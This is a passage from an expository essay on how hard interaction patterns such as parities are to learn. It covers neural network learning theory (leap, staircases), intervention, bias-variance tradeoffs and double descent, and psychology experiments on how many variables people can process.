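3. Compare the lamp with the product of *x*₁*x*₂ and each of the other 98 switches. Only *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is correlated with it.

That makes 297 comparisons. For the single product, the learner finds nothing in the first two steps and has to check up to 161,700 triples. With a thousand switches, the counts rise to 2,997 comparisons and up to 166 million triples.

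In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) used the same pair of rules to study neural networks. A rule has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. Majority has it because its three single-switch terms introduce every variable before the triple product. The researchers proved that a two-layer network, in a simplified limit of very many units, can learn a rule from a number of observations proportional to *n* only if the rule has this property. They also proved that the property is sufficient, except for a negligible set of rules.

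Most rules lie somewhere between a staircase and a single product. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) therefore defined the leap of a rule in *SGD learning on neural networks*. For each ordering of the rule's terms, they took the largest number of new variables that any term adds. The leap is the smallest of these numbers over all orderings. For example, *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆*x*₇ has a leap of 4, because the last term adds four variables to the three the learner already has.

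Their main conjecture is that the leap determines how long a standard network takes to learn a rule with few relevant variables. The training method is stochastic gradient descent, which nudges the network's weights after each observation in the direction that reduces its error. If each observation is used once, the number needed grows as *n*^(leap − 1), or as *n* if the leap is 1. For rules on six switches, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

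| Rule | Leap | Observations | With *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 6 | *n*⁵ | 10 billion |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 3 | *n*² | 10,000 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + … + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ | 1 | *n* | 100 |

All three rules have interaction order 6, so differences in how hard they are to find come from the size of the largest jump, not the total order. Linear methods choose their features before seeing any data, so they can't benefit from the lower-order steps and need on the order of *n*⁶ observations, or a trillion, for each rule.

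The exponent comes from the strength of the signal at the start of training. For a product of *k* switches, the signal that moves a network with random weights towards each relevant switch has a strength of about *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2). Random variation between observations is much larger, and averaging it away takes a number of observations proportional to the inverse square of the signal's strength, which is *n*^(*k*−1).

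In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network on 100 switches, using a rule with four terms that involved 1, 5, 9 and 14 switches. The error fell in four sudden drops with long plateaus between them. The network took roughly *n* steps to find the first switch, *n*³ for each of the next two groups of four, and *n*⁴ for the last group of five. Learning a 14-switch product directly would have taken about *n*¹³ steps.

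The general conjecture remains unproved. Their proof covers a class of rules with bell-curve (Gaussian) inputs instead of switches, under a modified form of training. For switches, they proved that any method relying on noisy correlations needs a number of queries that grows as *n*^leap. The leap is also of little use for judging how hard a rule is to learn when many variables are relevant. For example, if a rule consists of 50 main effects and one parity of 25 of those switches, a network would quickly find the 50 switches but might then struggle to work out the parity.

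How much this helps depends on how often interacting variables also have main effects. Statisticians call this tendency effect heredity and have measured it in real experiments. Rules built up in layers can also provide intermediate steps for the search.

### Neural networks on parity

A small network can represent a parity, but finding the right weights is difficult. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives a construction for a parity of *k* switches that uses *k* + 1 threshold units, each of which only checks whether a weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. For 20 switches, 21 units are therefore enough.

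In 2022 Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of *k* = 2 to 4 switches out of *n* = 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind succeeded at every size within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, close to the limit for statistical queries. For most of the training the networks seemed to make no progress, and then the error suddenly collapsed.

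Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of these networks did in a million runs, so they were not simply guessing. Barak and colleagues traced their success to a small difference between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant switches, which builds up long before the error starts to fall. On larger problems, however, the exponent got worse.

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, that a version of gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradients needs about *n*^(*k*−1) observations, the theoretical minimum for this kind of learner. The best earlier guarantee for a network of similar size was about *n*^(*k*+1). For five switches out of 100, this reduces the number from a trillion to 100 million, ignoring constants, but 27 observations would be nearly enough in principle.

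Another line of work changes the data. Uneven switches give almost every rule main effects. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) proved that if each switch has its own random bias, gradient descent can use these effects to learn, very probably, any rule on a few switches from about *n*² observations. They conclude that hard rules are rare, and suggest that this may help explain why gradient methods work so well on natural data. The argument is persuasive for rules on three or four variables. But *n*² leaves out a factor that depends on *k* and can be enormous, as in the earlier case of ten slightly uneven switches that took 30 trillion observations.

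Correlated variables can help even more. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), the outcome is the parity of three hidden variables, and the observed variables form clusters around them. Once there were enough observed variables, adding more barely changed how many observations a network needed.

In the largest recent set of experiments, ordinary networks needed far more examples than the information limit. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports more than 50,000 training runs on parities of half the switches in a box. A plain network reliably learned the rule for up to 16 switches with 8,000 examples and up to 22 with 80,000. In principle, about 14 observations would nearly be enough for 16 switches, and about 20 for 22. The 8,000 examples cover only about an eighth of the possible settings of 16 switches, so the networks were not just memorising.

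Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, behaved less predictably. With a fixed number of training steps, they did best with 8,000 examples and got worse with more. When every example was new, they failed on boxes with more than ten switches. The extra data can't have made the rule harder to identify, so the problem was that training became slower as the examples became more varied. When Paren increased the training steps along with the data, the Transformers learned boxes with up to 20 switches.

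Paren also trained networks on data with several patterns. Five weak patterns each predicted the outcome 60% of the time, and a strong one, a parity on separate switches, predicted it perfectly. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network generally failed to use the strong pattern once it involved a group of ten or more switches, although they could learn one in a group of 16 when no other pattern was present. This may be partly because the weak patterns added more switches, but the networks also fitted their training examples almost perfectly without finding the strong pattern.

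The same difficulty arises in problems other than parity. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) studies two classes of inputs that differ only in the phases of their component waves, so simple averages and correlations are the same for both. The number of observations gradient descent needed grew in proportion to the cube of the number of variables.

### Flipping the switches

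The strongest objection to treating parity as a model of hard patterns is that these figures assume the learner only watches, while people and animals often act on their surroundings. Flipping a switch reverses a parity lamp only if the switch is relevant, so a learner who can flip the switches needs 100 flips instead of a search through 75 million sets.

It can do even better when there are very many switches. The learner starts with any two settings that give different lamp states and creates a third by changing half the switches on which they differ. The third setting must give a different lamp state from one of the original two, so the learner keeps that pair and repeats. Each trial halves the number of differing switches until only one is left, and that one must be relevant. With a million switches, this takes about 20 trials for each relevant switch. The method works for any on/off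 rule.

Finding the relevant switches by experiment requires two settings with different outcomes, which are hard to find for some rules. Suppose a lamp with 100 switches comes on only when 20 of them are in the right positions, some up and some down. (This is an AND rule in which the learner doesn't know which way each switch should point.) Starting from a random setting, flipping a relevant switch changes the lamp only if the other 19 are already right, and the chance of that is 1 in 524,288. Someone who tries all 100 switches will almost certainly see the lamp stay off throughout. Lighting it once takes about a million random settings, and after that 100 flips reveal every relevant switch. The learner lacks information as well as computing time, since each random trial provides about 0.00002 bits, compared with 1 bit for parity. A learner who knows that the relevant switches must all be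 up can avoid this search by putting every switch up and then lowering them one at a time.

Intervention takes more readings when the lamp is noisy. The learner can read the lamp several times at each setting and take the most common result. For 99.9% confidence at each setting, this takes about 9 readings if the lamp misfires 10% of the time, 230 at 40% and 24,000 at 49%. For 100 switches, the totals are about 900, 23,000 and 2.4 million readings. These numbers can be impractical if each trial is a medical experiment, but they don't grow with the number of possible combinations.

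Imprecise control is a more serious problem. Suppose the lamp is reliable, but whenever the learner flips one switch, each of the others has a 10% chance of flipping too. Each of the other relevant switches then multiplies the signal by 0.8. Testing one switch takes roughly 60 trials if the parity involves 5 switches, 60,000 if it involves 20, and 40 billion if it involves 50. A change of policy or diet usually disturbs other things too, so most real interventions may be closer to this case than to a clean flip.

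Often nobody can change the variables deliberately. A researcher can't change a country's type of government to see whether it then goes to war. But if the variables happen to change one at a time, as they may in a system that drifts slowly, a learner who only observes gets the same information as one who experiments. If one randomly chosen switch out of 100 moves at each step, it takes about 520 steps on average for every switch to move at least once, and by then the learner has seen which ones affect the lamp.

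## How complex a theory a limited body of data can support

A learner with unlimited computing time would still have to decide how complex a theory to use. If the theory leaves out interactions, the learner misses part of the pattern, but including many of them means estimating more numbers from the same observations. With little data, a theory that is too simple can therefore predict better than one of the correct form.

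### Two measures of capacity

The capacity of a theory is the range of patterns it can represent. One measure is the number of adjustable terms. For 20 switches, a theory with a constant and main effects has 21 terms, one that adds the pairs has 211, and one that also adds the triples has 1,351. (People face a further limit, because they can keep only a few variables in mind at once.)

Another measure is the VC dimension, which takes its name from Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis and applies to families of yes-or-no rules. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which the family contains a matching rule however someone labels the cases. Suppose a lamp comes on when a dial is above some cutoff. A cutoff can produce either label for a single dial position. But no cutoff turns the lamp on at the lower of two positions and off at the higher, so the VC dimension is 1. For 20 switches,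 some families compare as follows:

| Family of rules | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| The lamp copies one switch | 4 |
| The lamp follows the parity of some set of switches | 20 |
| Weighted sum of switches with a cutoff | 21 |
| The same with pair terms | 211 |
| The same with pair and triple terms | 1,351 |
| Every possible rule | 1,048,576 |

If a family of rules can fit any labels on *N* cases, finding a rule that fits those cases is no evidence of a pattern. A learner with no preference among the rules needs a number of observations roughly proportional to the family's VC dimension before it can trust a good fit. The parity family has a small VC dimension even though its rules can involve interactions among up to 20 variables, so a learner who already knows that the rule is a parity needs few observations.

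For weighted sums, the VC dimension equals the number of terms, but for other rules it can differ from the number of adjustable numbers. The rule that a lamp is on whenever sin(*ωx*) is positive, where *x* is the dial position, has one adjustable number, *ω*. Its VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can fit any labels on suitably spaced dial positions.

### What a theory leaves out and what it misestimates

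Suppose a lamp's brightness depends on 20 switches and also flickers at random. The switches and the flicker each contribute a variance of 1. Main effects account for 70% of the variance from the switches, interactions between pairs for 20%, and interactions among triples for 10%. A learner fits all the terms up to some order by ordinary regression. Its error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the brightness without the flicker, so always predicting the average brightness gives an error of 1.

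The learner's error is roughly

omitted variance + (noise variance + omitted variance) × terms/*N*

Statisticians call the first part bias and the second part variance. The second part arises because everything the theory does not explain, including the omitted interactions and the flicker, disturbs the estimate of each coefficient. Each coefficient therefore has a squared error of about (noise variance + omitted variance)/*N*, and these errors add up over all the terms. For the main-effects theory and 1,000 observations, the two parts add up to 0.3 + 1.3 × 21/1,000 = 0.33.

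The cost of misestimation is higher when the number of terms is a sizeable fraction of *N*. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula for variables with bell-curve distributions, in which terms/(*N* − terms − 1) replaces terms/*N*. With that correction, the approximate errors for the lamp are:

| Observations | Main effects (21 terms) | With pairs (211 terms) | With triples (1,351 terms) |
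|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.40 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.39 | – |
| 5,000 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

(Dashes mark theories with nearly as many terms as observations, or more.)

The best order rises with the amount of data. With fewer than about 60 observations, the learner predicts best by ignoring the switches and using the average. Main effects are then best up to about 1,250 observations, pairs up to about 13,000, and triples beyond that. The theory with triples has the correct form at every sample size, yet with 5,000 observations it predicts worse than the main-effects theory.

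These figures are for a learner that includes every term of a given order, not just the few that may matter. A real learner doesn't know how the variance divides among the orders, so it can compare theories by setting aside some observations and checking which theory predicts them best.

### Interactions that look like noise

With 300 observations, the learner should use the main-effects theory. This theory will leave a variance of about 1.3 unexplained, and the learner may attribute all of it to flicker, although almost a quarter comes from interactions.

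The learner could discover the mistake by observing the same setting twice, since only the flicker differs between the two readings. But 20 switches have more than a million settings, so 300 random observations have only a 4% chance of including a repeat. With 5,000 observations there are about 12 repeated pairs, which is too few to measure the flicker accurately. With 20,000 there are about 190, but by then the learner has enough data to fit the triples.

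Scarce data force the learner to use a simple theory, and the interactions it omits add to the apparent noise, which increases the amount of data needed. In this example, estimating the main effects to a given precision takes 30% more observations than it would without the interactions. A learner who believes the remaining variation is pure chance also has little reason to collect more data.

The problem is much worse if interactions dominate. Suppose main effects account for only 10% of the variance that depends on the switches, pairs for 20% and triples for 70%. With 1,000 observations, the error is 0.94 for the main-effects theory and 1.16 for the theory with pairs. The lamp's brightness looks almost random, although the switches control it as much as before. With 5,000 observations, the theory with triples reduces the error to 0.37.

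### Confidence in theories that are too simple

Scarce data can also make people with simple theories more confident than people with correct ones. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) describes an auction for an asset that is worth more to an owner who can predict some quantity accurately. All the bidders see the same data and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but each considers only certain variables. The bidder who expects to predict best bids the most and wins.

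A bidder's expected error is the variance she attributes to noise plus her uncertainty about the coefficients. Suppose the quantity depends on 100 variables, of which Dr A considers one and Dr B considers all, and they start out equally confident. After five observations, Dr A has a fair idea of her one coefficient but Dr B has learned little about her 100, so Dr A expects a smaller error and wins. As data accumulate, Dr A has to attribute the effects of the other 99 variables to noise, and Dr B eventually becomes more confident. But if both were certain from the start how noisy the quantity is, Dr A would disregard her poor fit and keep winning.

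Montiel Olea and colleagues also simulated an auction with six variables, five of them relevant, and 63 bidders, one for each possible selection of variables. With a single observation, a bidder with a one-variable theory always won. As the data grew, successively larger theories took over. They prove that bidders who omit a relevant variable stop winning in very large samples, but that a bidder who includes an irrelevant one can keep winning some of the time.

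The most confident bidder wins such an auction but may not be the most accurate. The model therefore helps explain why overly simple theories can succeed in a competition, but it doesn't show that they predict well.

Csaszar and Ostler (2020), in *A Contingency Theory of Representational Complexity in Organizations*, model how complex a firm's picture of its environment should be. In their model, the best level of complexity generally depends more on what the firm knows about the environment than on how complex the environment is. The lamp example is similar, since the best theory changes with the number of observations while the lamp stays the same.

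They also find that the case for simple rules of thumb depends on managers knowing which variables matter most. When managers don't know this, complex representations usually do better. To see why, suppose that three of the 20 switches account for 0.6 of the lamp's 0.7 of main-effect variance. With different theories, the errors are about:

| Theory | 100 observations | 300 observations |
|---|---|---|
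| The three most important switches | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Three switches chosen at random | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| All 20 switches | 0.65 | 0.40 |

With 100 observations, a three-switch theory is the best choice if the learner already knows which three switches to use, but the worst if the learner has to guess them.

### How much of the data helps with prediction

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, measure learning by predictive information, which is the mutual information between the observations so far and all future ones. If *K* adjustable numbers describe the rule, the predictive information after *N* observations grows as

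(*K*/2) log₂ *N* bits

This is because *N* observations narrow each number to a range proportional to 1/√*N*. Four times as much data halves the range, which adds one bit to each number. For the 21-term theory, doubling the data adds 10.5 bits, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 observations or from 10,000 to 20,000. The gain from one more observation is proportional to *K*/*N*, which is the loss from misestimation in the earlier formula, expressed in different units.

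The total amount of data grows much faster. After 1,000 observations, the formula gives about 105 bits for the 21-term theory, while the switch settings alone take 20,000 bits to record. As *N* grows, the fraction of the data that helps with prediction shrinks towards zero.

Strictly, *K* counts the dimensions of the model, so two adjustable numbers that matter only through their sum count as one. The formula also holds only when *N* is much larger than the VC dimension. For a repeating sequence, predictive information stops growing once the learner knows its position in the cycle, while for a rule that no finite set of numbers describes, it can grow as a power of *N*. Bialek and colleagues therefore connect the growth of predictive information with the complexity of the rule to be learned.

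### Theories with more terms than observations

Large neural networks seem to contradict the idea that scarce data require simple theories. They can have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, fit those examples perfectly, including their noise, and still predict well. This is called benign overfitting.

In a related finding called double descent, a theory's error typically falls as it gains terms, rises to a peak where the number of terms equals the number of observations, and then falls again. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) notes that this happens in linear regression and kernel methods as well as neural networks. Beyond the peak, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that in linear problems, gradient descent from a suitable starting point finds the smallest such coefficients.

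Belkin and colleagues' formula gives these approximate errors for the original lamp with 300 observations:

| Terms | Error |
|---|---|
| 21 | 0.40 |
| 211 | 2.7 |
| 300 | infinite |
| 1,351 | 1.06 |
| All 1,048,576 products of switches | 1.00 |

The error falls again after the peak, but only to about the error of someone who ignores the switches when predicting. With every product available, the learner memorises the 300 settings it has seen and predicts the average for all others.

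Belkin and colleagues give an example in which a very large theory does better. The learner has 40 observations of 100 equally weak variables, and the noise variance is 1/25 of the signal variance. If the learner adds variables to the theory in random order, the total squared error, including noise, is lowest with all 100. By their formula, that error is 0.67, compared with 1.04 if the learner ignores the variables. In a second example, some variables matter much more than others and the learner knows their order of importance. The best theory then has about 14 terms and an error of 0.12, so a small theory is better if the learner knows which variables to include.

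The main reply to the objection is that successful large models have a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias: the model rules nothing out but uses complicated patterns only when simpler ones fit the data poorly. On three curve-fitting problems, he compared a polynomial of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty on each coefficient that increased with the degree of its term. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two on every problem and with every amount of data tested.

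The preference can also be hidden in how someone sets up the problem. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fit curves with a standard family of polynomials whose usual definition makes the higher-degree ones smaller. Gradient descent then favours low degrees because they can fit the data with smaller coefficients. The error depended heavily on the number of terms when there were fewer terms than observations, but hardly at all when there were many more. The strength of the preference for low degrees did affect the error, though a wide range of strengths worked well.

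The same approach works for the lamp. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) derives approximate error formulas for regression with penalties. If the learner uses all 1,351 terms with 300 observations and the same penalty on every term, its error is about 0.90 at best. If it penalises each order more heavily the smaller its true coefficients are, the error is about 0.34, below the main-effects theory's 0.40. So a theory with more than four times as many terms as observations can have a lower error than the best small one. But the learner mostly uses it as a small theory, recovering about 89% of each main effect, 19% of each pair term and 2% of each triple term.

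This success depends on the preference suiting the lamp. If triples account for 70% of the variance and main effects for only 10%, the same penalties give an error of 0.96. Even penalties perfectly suited to such a lamp lower the error only to 0.86, because 300 observations are too few to estimate 1,140 triple terms.

Simon and colleagues define the learnability of a pattern as the share of it that the learner recovers. They prove that the learnabilities of any complete set of uncorrelated patterns add up to at most *N*, so a preference can move learnability from one pattern to another but cannot increase the total. The theorem covers kernel regression, which includes the penalised regressions above. In their experiments with wide neural networks, the total was approximately *N*.

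The limit doesn't apply to every learner. If the lamp's brightness is a single product of three switches without flicker, a method that penalises all triples equally can recover at most 26% of it from 300 observations, but a learner who tests the 1,140 triples one by one would almost certainly identify the right one from 20 observations. With more switches or higher-order interactions, such a search runs into the computational problem described earlier.

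Wilson argues that counting parameters is a poor way to measure complexity, and that long-standing results already explain why large models can work. One of these results applies to any learner that assigns a probability to each rule before seeing the data. Suppose it gives a rule a probability of 2^(−*b*), which corresponds to a description of *b* bits. With 95% confidence, the rule's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on *N* observed cases by at most

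√((*b* ln 2 + 3) / (2*N*))

For 5,000 observations, this is about 9 percentage points for a 100-bit rule and 26 for a 1,000-bit rule, however many other rules the learner could have chosen. Wilson cites a guarantee of this type that the error rate is no more than 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters that sorts small photographs into ten classes.

These guarantees apply only if the learner finds a rule that fits well and has a short description in a language chosen in advance. They don't fully explain when fitting noise is harmless. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) calls that question unsolved for methods more general than least squares and reports that in practice overfitting often does a little harm.

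## Experiments on how many variables people can learn from

People who form theories from data can keep only a few variables in mind at once, while a computer can fit a theory with a thousand terms to a few thousand observations. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out how many variables people can keep in mind. Some of their experiments vary the number of variables a person sees (*n*), while others vary the number that matter (*k*) or the interaction order (*d*). These differences explain some of the apparent conflicts between their results.

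### Understanding an interaction on a graph

For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and his colleagues recruited 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to interpreting data. Each problem consisted of a bar graph of made-up results on an everyday topic and an incomplete description. The participant had to choose the wording that made the description match the graph. A graph of a two-way interaction might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. If the difference between carrot and chocolate also depends on whether the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way.

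Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took 8 bars, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32. Because extra bars alone could make a problem harder, the researchers compared each three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that had the same total number of bars and about as much text, and compared four-way interactions with pairs of three-way ones.

The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that participants' accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and that they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence fell too. At the four-way level, participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." The researchers concluded that four variables are about the limit of what people can process together.

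This experiment varied *d*, and *k* rose with it because every variable on a graph mattered. It tested whether people can understand an interaction that someone else has already found. The graphs contained no noise or irrelevant variables, and the descriptions had the right form. Someone who has to discover a four-way interaction in raw data also faces the problems of sample size and search, so the limit for discovery is probably lower.

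However, the limit applies to what people can do in their heads. With a pencil, anyone could work out the size of a four-way interaction from 16 bars with 15 subtractions: eight differences between pairs of bars, four differences between those differences, then two, then one. A five-way interaction takes 31 subtractions. Halford overstated the limit when he told his university that we would not be able to understand a five-dimensional world. Mathematicians work with spaces of far more than five dimensions, though they do it in steps and on paper.

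### Relational complexity and chunking

The theory behind the experiment comes from Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*. They define the complexity of a mental task as the number of interacting variables a person must consider at once to perform its hardest step. If your choice of restaurant depends on how much money you have, the relation has two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when you have plenty of money, the relation has three. If hunger also makes you extravagant, but only when you are not really poor, it has four.

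The number of steps in a task doesn't determine how hard it is. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each one is easy. Many people struggle to say what day tomorrow is if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. This puzzle is short, but its parts are hard to interpret separately. It becomes easy once we see that five days after the day before yesterday is three days from now, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

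Psychologists once thought that people could hold about seven separate items in mind, a figure from a 1956 paper by George Miller. Halford, Wilson and Phillips review later work that puts the number nearer four, with a range of about three to five. They also cite an informal survey that asked 30 academics and graduate students experienced with statistical interactions for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and 6 said four-way.

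They count the outcome as a variable, so by their count a three-way interaction involves four variables. In the 2005 paper, it is a four-way interaction that involves four variables. The two counts therefore differ by one, which matters little because the limit is soft according to the theory.

People obviously understand some things that involve more than four variables. The theory explains this in two ways, chunking and segmentation.

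Chunking means treating several related variables as one. Velocity is distance divided by time, a relation among three variables, but a driver can treat it as a single number on a dial. Someone who has done this can define acceleration as the change in velocity divided by time, treat that as a single number too, and then define force as mass times acceleration. This person never has to consider more than four variables at once. However, the relations inside a chunk become temporarily inaccessible. To work out how velocity changes when a journey takes longer, the driver has to go back to distance and time. Chunks also take experience to form, because the same parts have to go together consistently.

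Segmentation means dividing a task into steps and doing them one after another, as in the subtractions above or in adding long numbers. The person needs a plan for the steps, and making one requires some understanding of how the whole task fits together. This is why most people learn methods of arithmetic from a teacher instead of inventing them.

Some relations only appear to involve many variables. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. We can store this without loss in two simpler lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game was played. Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. The two lists would wrongly allow John to have played soccer at the school, so we have to keep person, game and place together. Halford, Wilson and Phillips determine how complex a relation is by splitting it into parts and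 checking whether the parts restore it.

Both methods are better for using a rule than for discovering one. A person who knows that a lamp follows the parity of 20 switches can predict it by counting the switches that are up. But someone who doesn't know the rule can't tell which switches to put in a chunk, because a chunk that lacks even one of them seems useless.

### Six ways to sort eight objects

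In *Learning and memorization of classifications*, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) studied how people discover rules. Participants learned to sort eight objects into two categories of four. The objects were all the possible combinations of three two-valued features, such as big or small, black or white, and triangle or square.

There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but only six types if we ignore which feature plays which part and which value counts as "up". Three of the types are the copying, majority and parity rules from the box of switches. In the table, the share of main effects is the sum of the squared coefficients of the single switches. The last column gives the number of times features appear in the shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not".

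| Type | Equivalent rule for the lamp | *k* | *d* | Share of main effects | Formula length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Copies A | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| II | Parity of A and B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| III | C decides whether it copies A or B | 3 | 2 | 50% | 4 |
| IV | Majority of A, B and C | 3 | 3 | 75% | 5 |
| V | Copies A, but does the opposite if B and C are both up | 3 | 3 | 25% | 6 |
| VI | Parity of A, B and C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

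In the classic result, people found Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard. Type VI was the hardest. People always saw three variables (*n* = 3), so the differences in difficulty came from *k*, *d* and the form of the rule.

People learned Type II faster than Type IV, which is surprising because single features correlate with the category in Type IV but not in Type II. One explanation is that people look for a rule that lets them ignore a feature. Type II depends on only two of the three features, so someone looking for such a rule has just three pairs to try. With a hundred features there would be 4,950 pairs, so this result does not show that people are good at finding parities in general.

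The advantage of Type II also depends on the objects. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, gave the same six tasks to 288 people, using objects whose features are hard to perceive separately, as the hue, brightness and saturation of a colour are. With these objects, Type II was harder than Types III, IV and V. If people can't attend to two features and ignore the third, they have to rely on overall similarity. That works badly for Type II, because objects that differ in a single relevant feature always belong to different categories.

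*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) extended this work to a much larger set of rules, which used three or four features and put two, three or four members in the category. According to *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000), participants saw pictures of amoebas that differed in features such as the shape and size of their nuclei, and learned to tell one "species" from the rest. How hard each species was to learn depended on the length of the shortest formula for it.

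Formula length fits the classic order of the six types fairly well, correctly ranking Type I as the easiest and Type VI as by far the hardest. But it doesn't separate Type II from Type III, and it can't explain why the order changed for Nosofsky and Palmeri's participants, since the formulas were the same. Formula length, like any description length, depends on the language used, and people who see a colour as a single quality may not be using the experimenter's list of features. Chater considers Feldman's result important but notes that it covers a restricted domain, and asks how far it extends to other kinds of learning.

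### More features, relevant and irrelevant

These experiments used at most four features, so they could not show what happens when *n* becomes large. Vong and colleagues varied *n* in an experiment with 886 people recruited online. Each participant saw 100 drawings of amoebas with 4, 10 or 16 pairs of possible legs, guessed which of two species each amoeba belonged to, and saw the right answer after each guess.

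One feature always pointed to the correct species 90% of the time. In one group, the other features were useless. In a second group, each of the others was right 70% of the time, and in a third, all the features were right 90% of the time. The differences in accuracy, in percentage points and with 95% intervals, were:

| Other features are right | Loss from 4 to 10 features | Loss from 4 to 16 features |
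|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (useless) | 11 (4 to 18) | 15 (7 to 22) |
| 70% of the time | 8 (1 to 14) | 11 (5 to 17) |
| 90% of the time | 1 (−5 to 7) | −2 (−8 to 4) |

Extra features therefore hurt people's learning only when they were useless or less useful than the best one. In the first group, *n* rose while *k* stayed at 1, whereas in the third both rose together. The interaction order was low throughout, because each feature provided separate evidence about the species and a learner could add it up.

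Everyday categories mostly resemble the third group. Birds tend to have feathers, beaks, wings and nests. Some birds lack one of these, but each is a fairly good sign that an animal is a bird. Psychologists call this a family resemblance structure. It helps explain how children learn such categories from a few examples, even though each example has many features.

People in the third group might have done equally well with 4 and 16 features only because the task was easy. Vong and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 888 people, in which all the features were equally reliable, at 90%, 80% or 70%. The number of features again made no difference. At 70%, people were right only 63% of the time in the last 20 trials, so they had room to improve.

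The participants could have improved a great deal. Someone who knew which way each feature pointed and went with the majority would have been right 78% of the time with 4 features and 95% with 16. Even someone who used only one feature would have been right 70% of the time. The extra features brought independent evidence, but the participants did not benefit from it.

To explain this, Vong and colleagues compared three models of a learner. The first used all the features and learned about them by Bayes' rule. It was more accurate than people in every condition, by about 14 to 25 percentage points in the first experiment. The second tested rules based on a single feature, one rule at a time, and dropped a rule after a mistake. The third kept a record of how each feature related to the species, but on each trial it learned about only one feature and used only that feature to decide. The second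 and third models both came within a few points of people's average accuracy. The third model usually fitted individuals best, although in the hardest conditions many people did no better than guessing.

The model explains both results with a single limit: the learner considers only one feature at a time. If only one feature is good, the learner has to search for it, and the search takes longer as useless features are added. If all the features are equally good, the learner can use any of them without searching, but gains nothing from the others.

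The reason for the limit is less clear. People may lack the memory or attention to use more features. They may also have a sensible habit of relying on a few, because real features often carry the same information, in which case a sixteenth adds little to the first few. The amoebas were unusual because their features were independent within each species. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether extra features help, and Vong and colleagues attribute most of the conflict to differences in how many of the features were useful. In the two studies where extra features seemed to help, something else about the categories had changed too.

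### Hard rules with very few variables

Patterns can be hard to detect even when there are very few variables. In *On the complexity of forming mental models*, Kendall and Oprea (2024) showed people a sequence of 12 inputs, each the letter *a* or *b*, with an output of *x* or *y* after each one. A fixed rule with no randomness produced the outputs. The participants then saw 12 more inputs and had to predict the output after each, with no feedback until the end. Participants counted as having found the rule if they got at least 11 of the 12 right, which someone guessing at random would do 0.3% of the time.

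The rules came in four kinds. Under an autonomous rule, the outputs follow a fixed cycle whatever the inputs are. Under an instruct rule, the input determines the output, for example *y* after *a* and *x* after *b*. Under a switch rule, one input changes the output from whatever it was before and the other leaves it as it is. A hybrid rule has one input of each of the last two types. Each kind had a simple version, which a machine with two internal states could carry out, and a longer version that needed three. In the main experiment, 99 people tried all eight rules, and the shares that found them were:

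| Kind of rule | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 76% | 73% |
| Instruct | 64% | 22% |
| Hybrid | 35% | 29% |
| Switch | 22% | 5% |

On average, people found the rule 41% of the time. The researchers chose sequences that only one rule with up to three states could have produced, so too little data cannot explain the failures. People who found the hard rules usually found the easy ones too, so they seemed to agree on which rules were hard. Participants spent a median of 39 seconds on predictions for the easiest rule and 103 seconds for the hardest.

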